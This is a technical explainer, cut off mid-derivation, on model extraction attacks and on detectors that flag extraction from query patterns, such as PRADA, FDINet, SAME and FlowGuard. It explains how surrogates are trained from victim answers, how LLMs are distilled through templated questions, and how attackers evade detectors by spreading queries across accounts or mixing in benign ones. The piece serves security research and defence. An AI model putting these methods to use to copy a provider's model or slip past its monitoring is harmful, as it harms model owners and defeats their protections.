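# Detecting model extraction from the distribution of queries, and where detection fails

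## How a model is copied through its queries

In model extraction, an attacker copies a machine-learning model that they can only query. The owner keeps the model on a server, and customers send it an image, a text or a row of figures through a programming interface and receive a prediction. Each prediction reveals a little about how the model behaves, and an attacker who collects enough of them can train a second model on them. The deployed model is called the victim model and the copy is called the surrogate model. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists "target" and "oracle" as other common names for the victim, and "substitute", "knockoff", "clone" and "student" for the surrogate. When the victim is a large language model, the copying is usually called distillation.

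Attackers copy models mostly for commercial reasons. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out that an attacker who pays for a few thousand queries can avoid paying for later ones. They added that a copy can leak information about private training data, and that a spammer with a copy of a spam filter can test messages against it at leisure. On Amazon's and BigML's prediction services, the researchers needed between 650 and 4,013 queries to produce exact equivalents of simple models they had trained in their own accounts.

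One defence is to monitor incoming queries and raise an alarm when the queries as a group differ from what ordinary customers send. Whether this can work depends on what the attacker sends.

### One extraction from start to finish

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, reproduced an attack on a classifier that distinguishes 200 bird species. They built this victim classifier from ResNet34, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained it further on 5,994 bird photographs, after which it identified the species correctly in 77.2% of test images.

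The attacker in the experiment has no information about the training data, and does not even know that the classes are birds. The attack has four steps:

1. Collect inputs. The attacker draws 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, 100 per category. Only 1% of the bird labels also occur in ImageNet.
2. Query the victim. The attacker sends every photograph and records the answer, a list of 200 probabilities. A picture of a teapot gets 200 bird probabilities like any other.
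3. Train the surrogate. The attacker takes a pre-trained ResNet34 and trains it to reproduce the recorded probabilities.
4. Measure the result. On the bird test set the surrogate scored 70.9%, or 0.91 of the victim's accuracy.

The query budget is the number of queries in the second step. Atli and colleagues ran the same attack with the same budget on four other victim models.

| Victim's task | Share of its labels also in ImageNet | Victim accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Ratio |
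|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 everyday object categories | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 0.97 |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 0.91 |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | none | 71.1% | 53.5% | 0.75 |
| 43 traffic signs | none | 98.1% | 94.8% | 0.97 |
| 10 animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | none | 94.6% | 88.2% | 0.93 |

Overlap between the attacker's photographs and the victim model's task is a poor predictor of how well the copying works. The traffic-sign model shares no labels with ImageNet, yet its copy performed almost as well as the original.

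These figures come from conditions that favored the attack, since the surrogate and victim had the same architecture and started from the same kind of pre-trained network. When Atli and colleagues attacked a small traffic-sign network that they had trained from scratch, the surrogate reached 54.5% against the victim's 91.5%. The attack's success also depends on how much information the victim returns. In a separate comparison on the bird model, the surrogate reached 54.8% when the victim returned full probabilities and 18.0% when it returned only the name of the winning class. For traffic signs, the same restriction lowered the result by less than one percentage point. Poorly chosen queries can also severely weaken the attack. When the queries were retina scans, surrogates of the other four victims scored between 3.9% and 41.9%.

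### Accuracy and fidelity

The fourth step can measure either accuracy or fidelity, which *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes. For an input $x$ with true class $y$, the victim predicts class $V(x)$ and the surrogate predicts $S(x)$. Accuracy is the probability that $S(x) = y$, and fidelity is the probability that $S(x) = V(x)$, whether or not the victim is right. If the victim mistakes a crow for a raven, a surrogate that makes the same mistake gains fidelity but loses accuracy. A thief who wants a working product cares about accuracy, while someone who wants to rehearse an attack on the victim needs fidelity, because an input that fools the surrogate should then also fool the victim.

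A surrogate trained on the victim's answers rarely reaches 100% fidelity, because training is partly random. In a test on small pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues gave the surrogate the victim's starting weights and order of training examples, leaving only tiny irregularities in the graphics hardware as a source of randomness. The two models agreed on 93.7% of test images, compared with 93.4% when nothing was held fixed.

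Agreement in that last condition fell to 60.2% on uniformly random pixels. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues had already reported two numbers, one on realistic test data and one on random points of the input space, and the two can differ widely. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) ran one of the Tramèr attacks on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Of the attacks they compared in that test, it gave the best agreement on random inputs, but its agreement score on actual digits was 6.3%.

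### Where the queries come from

Sorting attacks by the source of their inputs is the most useful for detection, because a detector works from those inputs. There are five main sources.

Some attacks compute synthetic queries from the current surrogate, the copy trained so far. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) train a rough surrogate on a handful of real examples, then create the next batch of queries by shifting each example in the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest. Each round doubles the set. When Juuti and colleagues ran a version of this attack, 100 real digits grew to 102,400 queries in ten rounds, so 99.9% of the queries were synthetic. Tramèr and colleagues start with random points, then search along lines for inputs close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where its predicted class changes.

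Very simple models can be copied without a surrogate. A logistic regression on $d$ features returns a probability $p$ with $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$. Each answer gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown parameters, so $d+1$ random queries are normally enough to solve for all of them.

Juuti and colleagues tested the Papernot attack on neural networks and measured 95.1% agreement between the copy and the victim on digits, but only 16.9% on traffic signs. Their own improved variants raised the traffic-sign figure to 62.5%. Papernot's main aim was to use the copy to craft images that the victim would misclassify, and a commercial service misclassified 84% of them.

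An attacker can also generate queries without any real data. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), a second network, the generator, turns random noise into images. It learns to produce images on which the surrogate and victim disagree most, while the surrogate learns to remove the disagreement. The attacker needs no photographs but has to send many more queries. *MisGUIDE* (2024) puts the number at roughly 20 million, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that such attacks need millions of queries, compared with thousands when the attacker uses public images. The approach has spread beyond images. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), random or task-agnostic queries can be enough against services built on BERT, an early language model. By contrast, when Papernot and colleagues tried plain random noise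 on image classifiers, their surrogates learned nothing.

An attacker can query the model with **public data from another domain**, as in the attack on the bird classifier. The attacker sends real photographs from a large public collection, chosen either at random or by a rule that favours the categories whose answers have been most useful so far. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) introduced this method in *Knockoff Nets* and used it to make a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. It is still a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two attacks.

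An attacker can query the victim with data from the victim's own domain, such as bird photographs to copy a bird classifier. Jagielski and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which the attacker has the victim's training images but not their labels. The attacker queries the victim for labels on a few images and uses the rest to learn what such images look like in general, a technique known as semi-supervised learning. On CIFAR10, where the victim scored 95.75%, 250 queries gave a surrogate with 87.98% accuracy and 88.79% fidelity. Ordinary training on 250 labeled images gave 53.35% accuracy and 53.61% fidelity, and even 4,000 labeled images did not match the semi-supervised result. This attack is hard to detect because the queries look normal and there are very few of them.

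An attacker can write a question template, fill it with thousands of subjects, ask a language model the resulting questions and follow-up questions about its answers, then train another model on the text. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work that reproduced performance like that of OpenAI's 2022 model GPT-3.5 with minimal resources, and later work that reduced the resources needed by using better prompts. A single question of this kind can look like a customer's, so the evidence lies mainly in the number of questions and their similarity to each other. Providers also look for these signs when detecting campaigns against commercial models.

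### What detection assumes

Detection works while queries are arriving, when the owner can still refuse, delay or alter the answers. Watermarks and fingerprints are used later, once someone has found a suspicious model. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes a watermark designed for extraction. The server gives wrong answers to a secretly chosen share of each client's queries, under 0.5%. A surrogate trained on those answers learns the errors, and the owner can later test a suspect model on the same inputs to see whether it repeats them. A fingerprint uses peculiarities that the victim model already has and that copies tend to inherit, so the server doesn't need to falsify any answers.

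Neither stops the copying, and DAWN works only if the thief offers the surrogate to the public. The term "detection" is not used consistently. Oliynyk and colleagues apply it to watermarks too, because the owner can use them to discover that a theft has happened. The two approaches can also work together. Atli and colleagues note that giving honest customers wrong answers may be unacceptable for some models, such as a malware scanner, so the owner has to detect the attacker before planting a watermark.

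All detection from the distribution of queries assumes that extraction queries, taken together, are distributed differently from benign traffic, the queries of users who are not trying to copy the model. Each query may look normal on its own. For example, ten thousand good bird photos spread evenly over 200 species could stand out if real birdwatchers mostly send photos of robins. If the two distributions are the same, no rule that looks only at the queries can help, because it will flag attackers and customers equally often.

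In 2018 and 2019, it was plausible to assume that attackers lacked natural data like the victim's. Juuti and colleagues observed that extraction attacks up to then had worked without a large set of natural samples, so attackers had to generate their queries artificially, which left traces of the procedure they used. PRADA, their detector, looks for these traces in the distances between one client's queries. Szyller and colleagues still called the lack of natural data from the victim's distribution the attacker's main limitation. Knockoff Nets weakened the assumption by using real photographs as queries, but their subjects differed from those in the victim's data. A filter could still look for out-of-distribution queries, meaning inputs unlike the data the victim was trained on or normally receives.

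The assumption that an attacker lacks data resembling the victim's training data concerns the attacker's resources, and nothing in the extraction procedure requires it. Jagielski and colleagues thought it natural for an attacker to have unlabelled data, since the victim supplies the labels. Atli and colleagues argued that search engines, research datasets and data vendors can provide unlabelled data in any domain, so it is unrealistic to count on the attacker lacking it. They concluded that this type of detection fails against an attacker who has such data. Four of the five people who reached that conclusion had built PRADA. *D-ADD* (2025) still describes attackers as typically having little or no access to the victim's training data. That is often true of the training set itself, but an attacker can do well with data that merely resembles it. Such data is surely harder to get in some domains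 than in others, and hospital scans are scarcer than pictures of birds. Resemblance is also harder to define when the inputs are graphs, as they are for graph neural networks, which predict from nodes and the links between them.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Most detectors reduce a group of queries, called a traffic window, to a single score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A window can contain queries from one account or many. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attack cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that do.

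Suppose an owner scores 1,000 benign windows and 50 attack windows from 0 to 1, with attacks tending to score higher. At a threshold of 0.7, 40 attack windows and 20 benign ones trigger an alarm, so the TPR is 40/50 = 80% and the FPR is 20/1,000 = 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches 48 attack windows, a TPR of 96%, but also flags 100 benign ones, an FPR of 10%. False alarms rise from 20 of 60 alarms to 100 of 148. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better score reduces both. The TPR and FPR also don't reflect how rare attacks are. With 5 attack windows instead of 50, the 0.7 threshold would produce about 4 true alarms and 20 false ones at the same TPR and FPR.

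Published rates also depend on what counts as a case. Juuti and colleagues count false alarms over sequences of queries from benign clients, while Atli and colleagues judge each image separately. On the bird classifier, Atli and colleagues' filter caught 93% of the attacker's images and let through 93% of the legitimate ones (the true negative rate), so its FPR was 7%. A customer who sends 100 bird photographs would have about seven of them flagged.

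## Scoring each query against benign data

The simplest detector scores each query by how much it differs from benign data, and flags the query if the score exceeds a threshold. The owner can respond to each flag immediately or wait until an account has too many.

Counting flags over many queries can make a mediocre filter useful. If an attacker and a customer each sent 100 queries, the filter for the bird classifier would flag about 93 of the attacker's and about 7 of the customer's. An alarm at 50 flags would separate them almost perfectly if the filter's errors were independent, but often they aren't, because a customer with a poor camera may take a hundred poor photographs. Counting also requires the owner to know which queries come from the same sender. Atli and colleagues judge each query separately, and point out that an attacker gains nothing against such a filter by spreading queries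 over many accounts.

### Three common scores

A classifier with $K$ classes first computes $K$ raw numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, called logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

$$p_y(x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the highest of these probabilities, $\max_y p_y(x)$, as the score. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen normal input scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one, so guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was 95% for a CIFAR10 classifier with photographs of scenes as the foreign inputs. But the probability is a misleading measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the highest probability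 averaged 91%.

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps information that softmax discards:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

$T$ is a constant, usually 1, and a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (10, 0, 0) and (5, −5, −5) give identical probabilities, but their energies are about −10 and −5. Energy also reflects the overall level of the logits, which matters because training lowers the energy of inputs like the training data. In one case, a CIFAR10 classifier gave a normal image a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

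Liu and colleagues count an outlier that gets through as a false positive, the reverse of the usage in attack detection. Converted to that usage, their result is that at an FPR of 5%, the highest probability caught 49% of outliers and energy caught 67%, averaged over six collections of images. However, the highest probability had a slightly better AUROC on two of the six collections, textures and house numbers.

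The Mahalanobis score uses the features, the list of numbers $\phi(x)$ from which the network computes its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The score is

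$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(\phi(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

This score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class, measured in units of normal variation, so a deviation of 3 counts for much more in a feature that usually varies by 0.5 than in one that usually varies by 10. When images of house numbers were the outliers for a CIFAR10 classifier, the plain score caught 55% of them at a false positive rate of 5%, while the classifier's highest class probability caught 32%. The score caught 96% after Lee and colleagues combined several layers of the network and slightly adjusted each input before scoring it. ODIN, an earlier method that adjusts the input to raise its top probability, caught 87%.

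There are many later variants. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists one that uses the distance from the query to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in feature space.

### Detectors that learn from outliers

Researchers designed these scores to find inputs on which a model should not be trusted, whoever sends them. Atli and colleagues tried three of them on an extraction attack, alongside their own filter, a separate classifier that learns to distinguish the victim's data from everything else. To build the filter, they took ResNet101, a larger network already trained on ImageNet, and replaced its last layer with a logistic regression. They trained only this layer, using the victim's training images and, as outliers, 90,000 random ImageNet photographs. In the test, the attacker sent 10,000 other ImageNet photographs and customers sent the victim's test images.

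| Victim's task | Filter: TPR / FPR | Highest probability: TPR at 5% FPR | ODIN: TPR at 5% FPR | Mahalanobis: TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 everyday object categories | 63% / 44% | 13% | 11% | 5% |
| 200 bird species | 93% / 7% | 39% | 43% | 12% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 99% / 1% | 5% | 49% | 99% |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% / 1% | 77% | 94% | 89% |
| 10 animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 96% / 4% | 33% | 60% | 91% |

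None of the three scores works across all five tasks. The Mahalanobis score detected nearly every query against the eye-disease model and almost none against the bird model, so an owner who picks a score from published benchmarks could easily pick the wrong one.

The trained filter did well on four tasks and badly on everyday objects, the task that overlaps most with ImageNet. Its false positive rate on that task was 44%. At the same rate, scoring queries by the highest probability would have caught 87% of the attack, more than the filter did, but no service could accept flagging 44% of its customers' queries.

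The test favoured the filter because its outliers and the attacker's queries came from the same collection. Atli and colleagues repeated it with 20,000 photographs from another collection, OpenImages, and the results barely changed. However, OpenImages also consists of general photographs, so this second test doesn't show how the filter would handle synthetic queries.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, build the detector into the victim model. They noticed that a CIFAR10 classifier gave lower top probabilities to queries from two extraction attacks than to benign images, and they widened this gap with a technique called outlier exposure. The victim trains on normal data $D_{in}$ and outliers $D_{out}$ together, to minimise

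$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{in}}[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{out}}[\mathcal{L}(f(x'), U)]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's list of probabilities, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $U$ gives every class the same probability. The model learns to classify normal data accurately and to give every class roughly the same probability on outliers.

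Suspicious queries get wrong answers. A second model $\hat{f}$ trains on the same data to avoid the correct class, and the server returns a mixture:

$$y' = (1-\alpha) f(x) + \alpha \hat{f}(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\nu (y_{max} - \tau)}}$$

where $y_{max}$ is the victim's highest probability, $\tau$ the threshold and $\nu = 1000$. With so large a $\nu$ the mixture is practically a switch. If $y_{max}$ is 0.01 above the threshold, $\alpha$ is about 0.00005, and if it is 0.01 below, $\alpha$ is about 0.99995.

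Kariyappa and Qureshi report that this lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 40% and lowered accuracy for benign users by less than 0.5%. In their most striking comparison, on a task with 17 kinds of flower, an attacker with 50,000 queries obtained a copy with 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that distorts the answers to all queries. However, that setting lowered accuracy for benign users from 98.2% to about 91%, or about seven more wrong answers in every hundred.

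Later tests of outlier exposure were less favourable. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (*SAME*, 2023) tested it on CIFAR10 against Knockoff Nets, the attack that uses public photographs, and measured an AUROC of 77%. To catch 95% of the attacker's queries, the owner would have had to flag about 61% of normal ones. On handwritten digits, against slightly altered copies of real examples, the AUROC was 59%. They argue that the performance of any detector of this type depends on how closely the outliers it was trained on resemble the queries attackers send.

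FDINet, by Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, also learns from outliers, but it measures distances inside the victim model and then takes a vote. For each class $c$, the owner selects $K$ training images that the victim classifies with high confidence, called anchors. When the victim assigns a query $x$ to class $c$, the detector compares the query with each anchor $x_{c,j}$ of that class at several layers $l$ of the network:

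$$I_j^l(x) = \lVert F^l(x) - F^l(x_{c,j}) \rVert_2$$

These distances make up the feature distortion index. For CIFAR10, 100 anchors and 5 layers give 500 distances per query. A small neural network, trained on the victim's data and a set of outliers, uses the distances to label the query benign or malicious. The detector then checks 50 queries from one client and raises an alarm if the share labelled malicious exceeds a threshold. Yao and colleagues set this threshold at three standard deviations above the average for benign data.

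| Victim's task | Alarm threshold | Benign queries labelled malicious, on average | Detection, public images (Knockoff Nets) | Detection, generated images | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 47% | under 34.6% | 80.3% | 100% | 1.7–4.1% |
| Traffic signs | 77% | under 44.2% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Faces | 33% | under 17.4% | 83.9% | 100% | 0–0.3% |
| Skin cancer | 51% | under 9.3% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 0% |

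The alarm needs only 50 queries, whereas PRADA, which looks at the distances between one client's queries, detected nothing in that many. The low false positive rate comes largely from the vote. With a threshold of 77%, 38 of a client's 50 traffic-sign queries can look malicious without setting off the alarm.

Two features of the experiment probably inflate FDINet's results. For three of the four tasks, the detector's outliers came from the same collection as the attacker's public images, though the images themselves differed. The benign data also came from the same source as the victim's training data. Detection was weakest on CIFAR10, where Yao and colleagues note that the attacker's images partly overlap with the victim's.

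Yao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector. One had a few of the victim's training images and altered each query so that its features in a public network resembled those of the training images. Detection of the Knockoff Nets attack on CIFAR10 fell to between 32% and 51%, while detection of generated images stayed near 100%. Another attacker mixed benign queries with the extraction queries until the vote was benign, which took 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total. That increase would hardly deter someone whose attack costs $30, the figure Orekondy and colleagues gave for copying a commercial service, though Yao and colleagues present it as a success. FDINet can also compare the indices of different accounts to look for attackers working together.

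### Detectors that learn from benign data alone

An owner who can't predict the attacker's queries can model the benign data and flag queries that fit it poorly. SAME, by Xie and colleagues, measures fit with a masked autoencoder, a network that restores images with parts hidden. The network trains only on the owner's data, so it restores familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

This fails when the attacker takes a few real images and alters them slightly, since the autoencoder restores those well too. Xie and colleagues therefore train an auxiliary model $F_{aux}$ to reproduce the victim's answers from reconstructed images. For a normal query, the victim's answer to the original and the auxiliary model's answer to the reconstruction should agree. For an altered image they tend to differ, because the alteration affects the two models differently. The score adds the two errors, with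 a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$S(x) = \alpha \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + (1-\alpha) \lVert F_V(x) - F_{aux}(\hat{x}) \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $F_V$ the victim. The owner doesn't need outliers, query histories or access to the inside of the victim model.

On handwritten digits, SAME had an AUROC of 99% against Knockoff Nets and 93% against altered images. On CIFAR10, its AUROC was 98% for generated images, 84% for natural images and 81% for altered ones. (The paper's text gives 92.5% for natural images, which conflicts with its table.) Catching 95% of attack queries on CIFAR10 meant also flagging 44% of normal queries when the attacker used natural images and 57% with altered ones. SAME did better than outlier exposure in the same experiment, but these false alarm rates are far too high for a live service.

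The problem grows when attacks are rare. In another CIFAR10 test, Xie and colleagues made 1% of the queries malicious. Catching 95% of those meant also flagging 61% of the benign queries. Out of 10,000 queries, that would be 95 correct flags and about 6,060 false ones.

*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Holz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability density of benign data directly. It is meant to protect models that detect intrusions in energy networks. An attacker with a copy of such a model could use it to develop attack traffic that the original would miss. These models often return only "attack" or "benign", so the owner can't defend them by distorting output probabilities and must stop the queries instead.

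Their detector uses flow matching. A neural network $f_\theta$ learns a velocity for every point and time, such that points starting as random noise at time 0 flow into the shape of the benign data by time 1. To score a query, the detector runs the flow backward from $x$ to its starting point $z_0$ and computes

$$\log p_1(x) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{tr}\left(\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial z}(z_t, t)\right) dt$$

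The first term is the log density of the starting point under the noise distribution, a standard Gaussian. The integral corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space along the way. The detector blocks a query if the result is below a threshold, which the owner sets using benign validation data. In an example with ten queries and a threshold of 5,000, the benign images scored between 8,479 and 16,886 and the attacker's images between −1,504 and −1,349.

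Although Schwarzer and colleagues designed FlowGuard for network traffic, they tested it on CIFAR10 images. They used two attacks that generate queries without real data, MAZE and DisGUIDE. Each test had 200 attack queries and 200 benign ones, and the attack queries came from either one account or 100.

| Detector | FPR | MAZE: TPR, 1 account | MAZE: TPR, 100 accounts | DisGUIDE: TPR, 1 account | DisGUIDE: TPR, 100 accounts |
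|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 0% | 84.0% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| FDINet | 53% | 54.5% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| FlowGuard | 17% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% |

FlowGuard's results don't change with the number of accounts because it ignores accounts. The same would be true of any filter that scores each query on its own, including the one by Atli and colleagues. PRADA's collapse is unsurprising because PRADA compares a client's queries with each other, and 200 queries spread over 100 accounts average two per account, which is too few for that comparison.

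Schwarzer and colleagues counted FDINet's errors query by query, whereas the FPR of a few percent that Yao and colleagues reported was for a vote over 50 queries. That could account for much of the difference between 53% and the lower figure, but it doesn't explain the MAZE result, where FDINet did no better than guessing.

FlowGuard blocked 34 of the 200 benign images, an FPR of 17%. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is also thin, since they used one dataset, one victim model and one run per condition. They tested no attack that uses natural photographs, although density models can fail on real images. They cite earlier work in which such models trained on CIFAR10 gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to their own training data.

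### When the attacker's queries are ordinary

FDINet and SAME caught almost all generated images but missed more of the natural photographs on CIFAR10. Atli and colleagues concluded that such detectors fail against an attacker whose data resembles the victim's. They argue that in the extreme case their own filter would do no better than random guessing and would wrongly flag half of the legitimate queries.

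The 50% figure is a prediction. The closest measurement comes from the model for everyday objects, whose categories overlap heavily with the attacker's photographs. At a false positive rate of 5%, the three scores caught 13%, 11% and 5% of the attack queries. Flagging queries at random at the same rate would have caught 5%.

Counting flags doesn't help against the CIFAR10 attack by Jagielski and colleagues, which needed only 250 queries, all drawn from the victim's own training images. Even if the filter flagged those images as often as new ones, its 4% false positive rate would produce about ten flags, the same number as for a customer who sent 250 ordinary pictures.

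Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that many attackers lack data that represent the victim's task. Such an attacker might try to copy the whole system, including its false answers, or to learn only from the true ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that few of the attacker's queries would pass as normal, so the attacker would need many more queries, and that the owner could ban accounts that send many out-of-distribution queries. This argument holds only "in the absence of a way to reliably generate in-distribution inputs", so it fails if, as Atli and colleagues think, such inputs are easy to get.

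Atli and colleagues instead considered requiring every customer to pay in advance for more than 100,000 queries. Splitting an attack among many accounts would then no longer make economic sense, but small customers couldn't afford the service. They expected identity checks and rate limits to slow an attack but not prevent it, and recommended more work on watermarks and fingerprints. Schwarzer and colleagues limited their claim to attacks without real data, and acknowledged that an attacker who optimised queries against their density model could narrow the gap.

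The objection is weaker for owners with unusual data, which an attacker will struggle to find. The filter by Atli and colleagues worked best on traffic signs and retina scans, and they recommend it for models with specific tasks rather than for general-purpose classifiers.

### When customers' queries are unusual

Most of these experiments took their benign queries from the victim's own test set, which Atli and colleagues state as an assumption. Real customers also submit photos of unrelated subjects, upload screenshots by mistake or use the model for purposes its owner never considered. The published FPRs are therefore closer to a best case than to what a deployed detector would produce.

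Hendrycks and Gimpel's results suggest how ordinary variation affects a score. They trained a model on newspaper text to label each word's part of speech, then gave it tweets and blog posts. The model's highest probability distinguished newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, and from blog posts with an AUROC of 61%. The tweets and blog posts were honest inputs in a different style, but a threshold on this score would flag them more often than newspaper text.

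The classifier's highest class probability also falls when an input is merely difficult. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, this probability separated the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes with an AUROC of 87%. A detector that relies on it will therefore flag customers with hard cases, who may need the model most, more often than customers with easy ones.

The harm to a wrongly flagged customer depends on how the owner responds. Adaptive Misinformation treats the sender of an out-of-distribution query as malicious and returns a deliberately wrong answer without telling the customer. Kariyappa and Qureshi let the owner lower the threshold until accuracy for benign users is acceptable, but they measure that accuracy on in-distribution inputs, which leaves out the customers most likely to be misled. Xie and colleagues suggest a milder response: the customer's computer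 must solve a puzzle before receiving the answer, and the puzzle gets harder as the score rises. A customer who sends unusual queries then waits longer but still gets a correct answer.

Yao and colleagues rely on the vote, and advise raising its threshold because benign clients may occasionally send suspicious queries. In their tests, raising the threshold noticeably reduced detection of attacks that use natural images. It also helps only customers who send odd inputs occasionally. A clinic whose scanner produces darker images than the training data would still be flagged, because all 50 of its 50 queries would look odd.

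## Testing the spacing between a client's queries

A detector that compares the clinic's dark scans with the training data flags all of them, even though the distances between the scans may be ordinary. Many attacks make each new query by altering an earlier one, which often gives the queries unusual spacing. Some detectors therefore measure only the distances between one client's queries. They don't rely on outliers or a model of benign inputs, although the owner still needs some benign traffic to set the alarm threshold.

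### How PRADA works

PRADA, by Juuti and colleagues, keeps a list $D$ of distances for each client. For each class $c$ it also keeps a reference set $G_c$ of the client's earlier queries and a threshold $T_c$. Each new query $x$ goes through these steps:

1. The victim model assigns $x$ to a class $c$.
2. If $G_c$ is empty, $x$ becomes its first member, with a joining distance of 0, and $T_c$ starts at 0. Nothing goes into $D$.
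3. Otherwise, PRADA measures the distance from $x$ to every member of $G_c$ and adds the smallest, $d_{min}$, to $D$. For images, Juuti and colleagues use the Euclidean distance between pixel values.
4. If $d_{min}$ exceeds $T_c$, $x$ joins $G_c$ with $d_{min}$ as its joining distance. PRADA then subtracts the standard deviation of all the joining distances from their mean, and raises $T_c$ to the result if that is higher than the old value.
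5. Once $D$ holds more than 100 distances, PRADA leaves out any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. One freak image therefore can't cause an alarm.
6. PRADA computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic $W$ on the remaining distances and raises an alarm if $W$ is below a threshold $\delta$. If a later query brings $W$ back up to $\delta$, PRADA withdraws the alarm.

Suppose a client's first "7" enters the reference set. The second is 10 units away, so PRADA records 10 and adds the image to the set. The third is 8 units from its nearest neighbour in the set and is also added. The distances for these three images are 0, 10 and 8, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4.3, so the threshold rises to 1.7. The fourth image is a slightly altered copy of the third, 1 unit away. Because this distance is below the threshold, PRADA leaves the image out of the reference set, but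 it still records the 1 in $D$, where it counts as evidence.

Leaving near-copies out of the reference sets saves memory. After a simulated client sent 6,000 digit images, the sets held 3,374 of them and took up 1.9 MB. The sets for traffic signs took up about 30 MB per client, and Juuti and colleagues estimate that a server with a few hundred clients at once would need a few gigabytes.

The Shapiro-Wilk statistic measures how closely a set of values follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

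$$W = \frac{(a_1 d_{(1)} + \dots + a_n d_{(n)})^2}{(d_1 - \bar{d})^2 + \dots + (d_n - \bar{d})^2}$$

Here $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the distances, $d_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest of them, $\bar{d}$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ reflect where the sorted values of a normal sample fall on average. $W$ is the squared correlation between the sorted values and these constants, so it is close to 1 for a normal sample and lower for anything else. With three values, the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. The values 1, 2, 3 give $W = 1$, while 1, 1, 4 give $W = 4.5/6 = 0.75$.

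Juuti and colleagues also tried two other normality tests, Anderson-Darling and K-squared, but chose Shapiro-Wilk because its statistic differed most between benign and attack queries. Statisticians normally convert $W$ into a p-value, but PRADA compares $W$ directly with $\delta$. This is sensible because real distances are never exactly normal, and with thousands of them even a trivial departure from normality would produce a tiny p-value.

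### Why the distances should look normal

The distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follows a normal distribution. The squared distance between two images is a sum of small contributions, one per pixel, and a sum of many independent contributions is close to normal. If two images are 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the MNIST digits, and every pixel is a random value between 0 and 1, the squared distance has 784 terms that average 1/6 each. The distance is therefore about 11.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.24.

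Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between benign queries to follow a roughly normal distribution too. The argument is loose, since neighbouring pixels in a real photograph aren't independent, and PRADA records the distance to the nearest reference image rather than to a random one. The minimum of many normal values has a skewed distribution, and the minimum shrinks as the reference set grows. The case for PRADA therefore depends on measurements. In the examples they plotted, 200 digits and 600 Belgian traffic signs produced distances that were close to normally distributed.

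Attacks that alter earlier queries produce a very different picture. The attack by Papernot and colleagues moves each pixel up or down by a fixed step $\lambda$. If all $n$ pixels move and none reaches its limit, the new image lies at a distance of exactly

$$\sqrt{n \lambda^2} = \lambda \sqrt{n}$$

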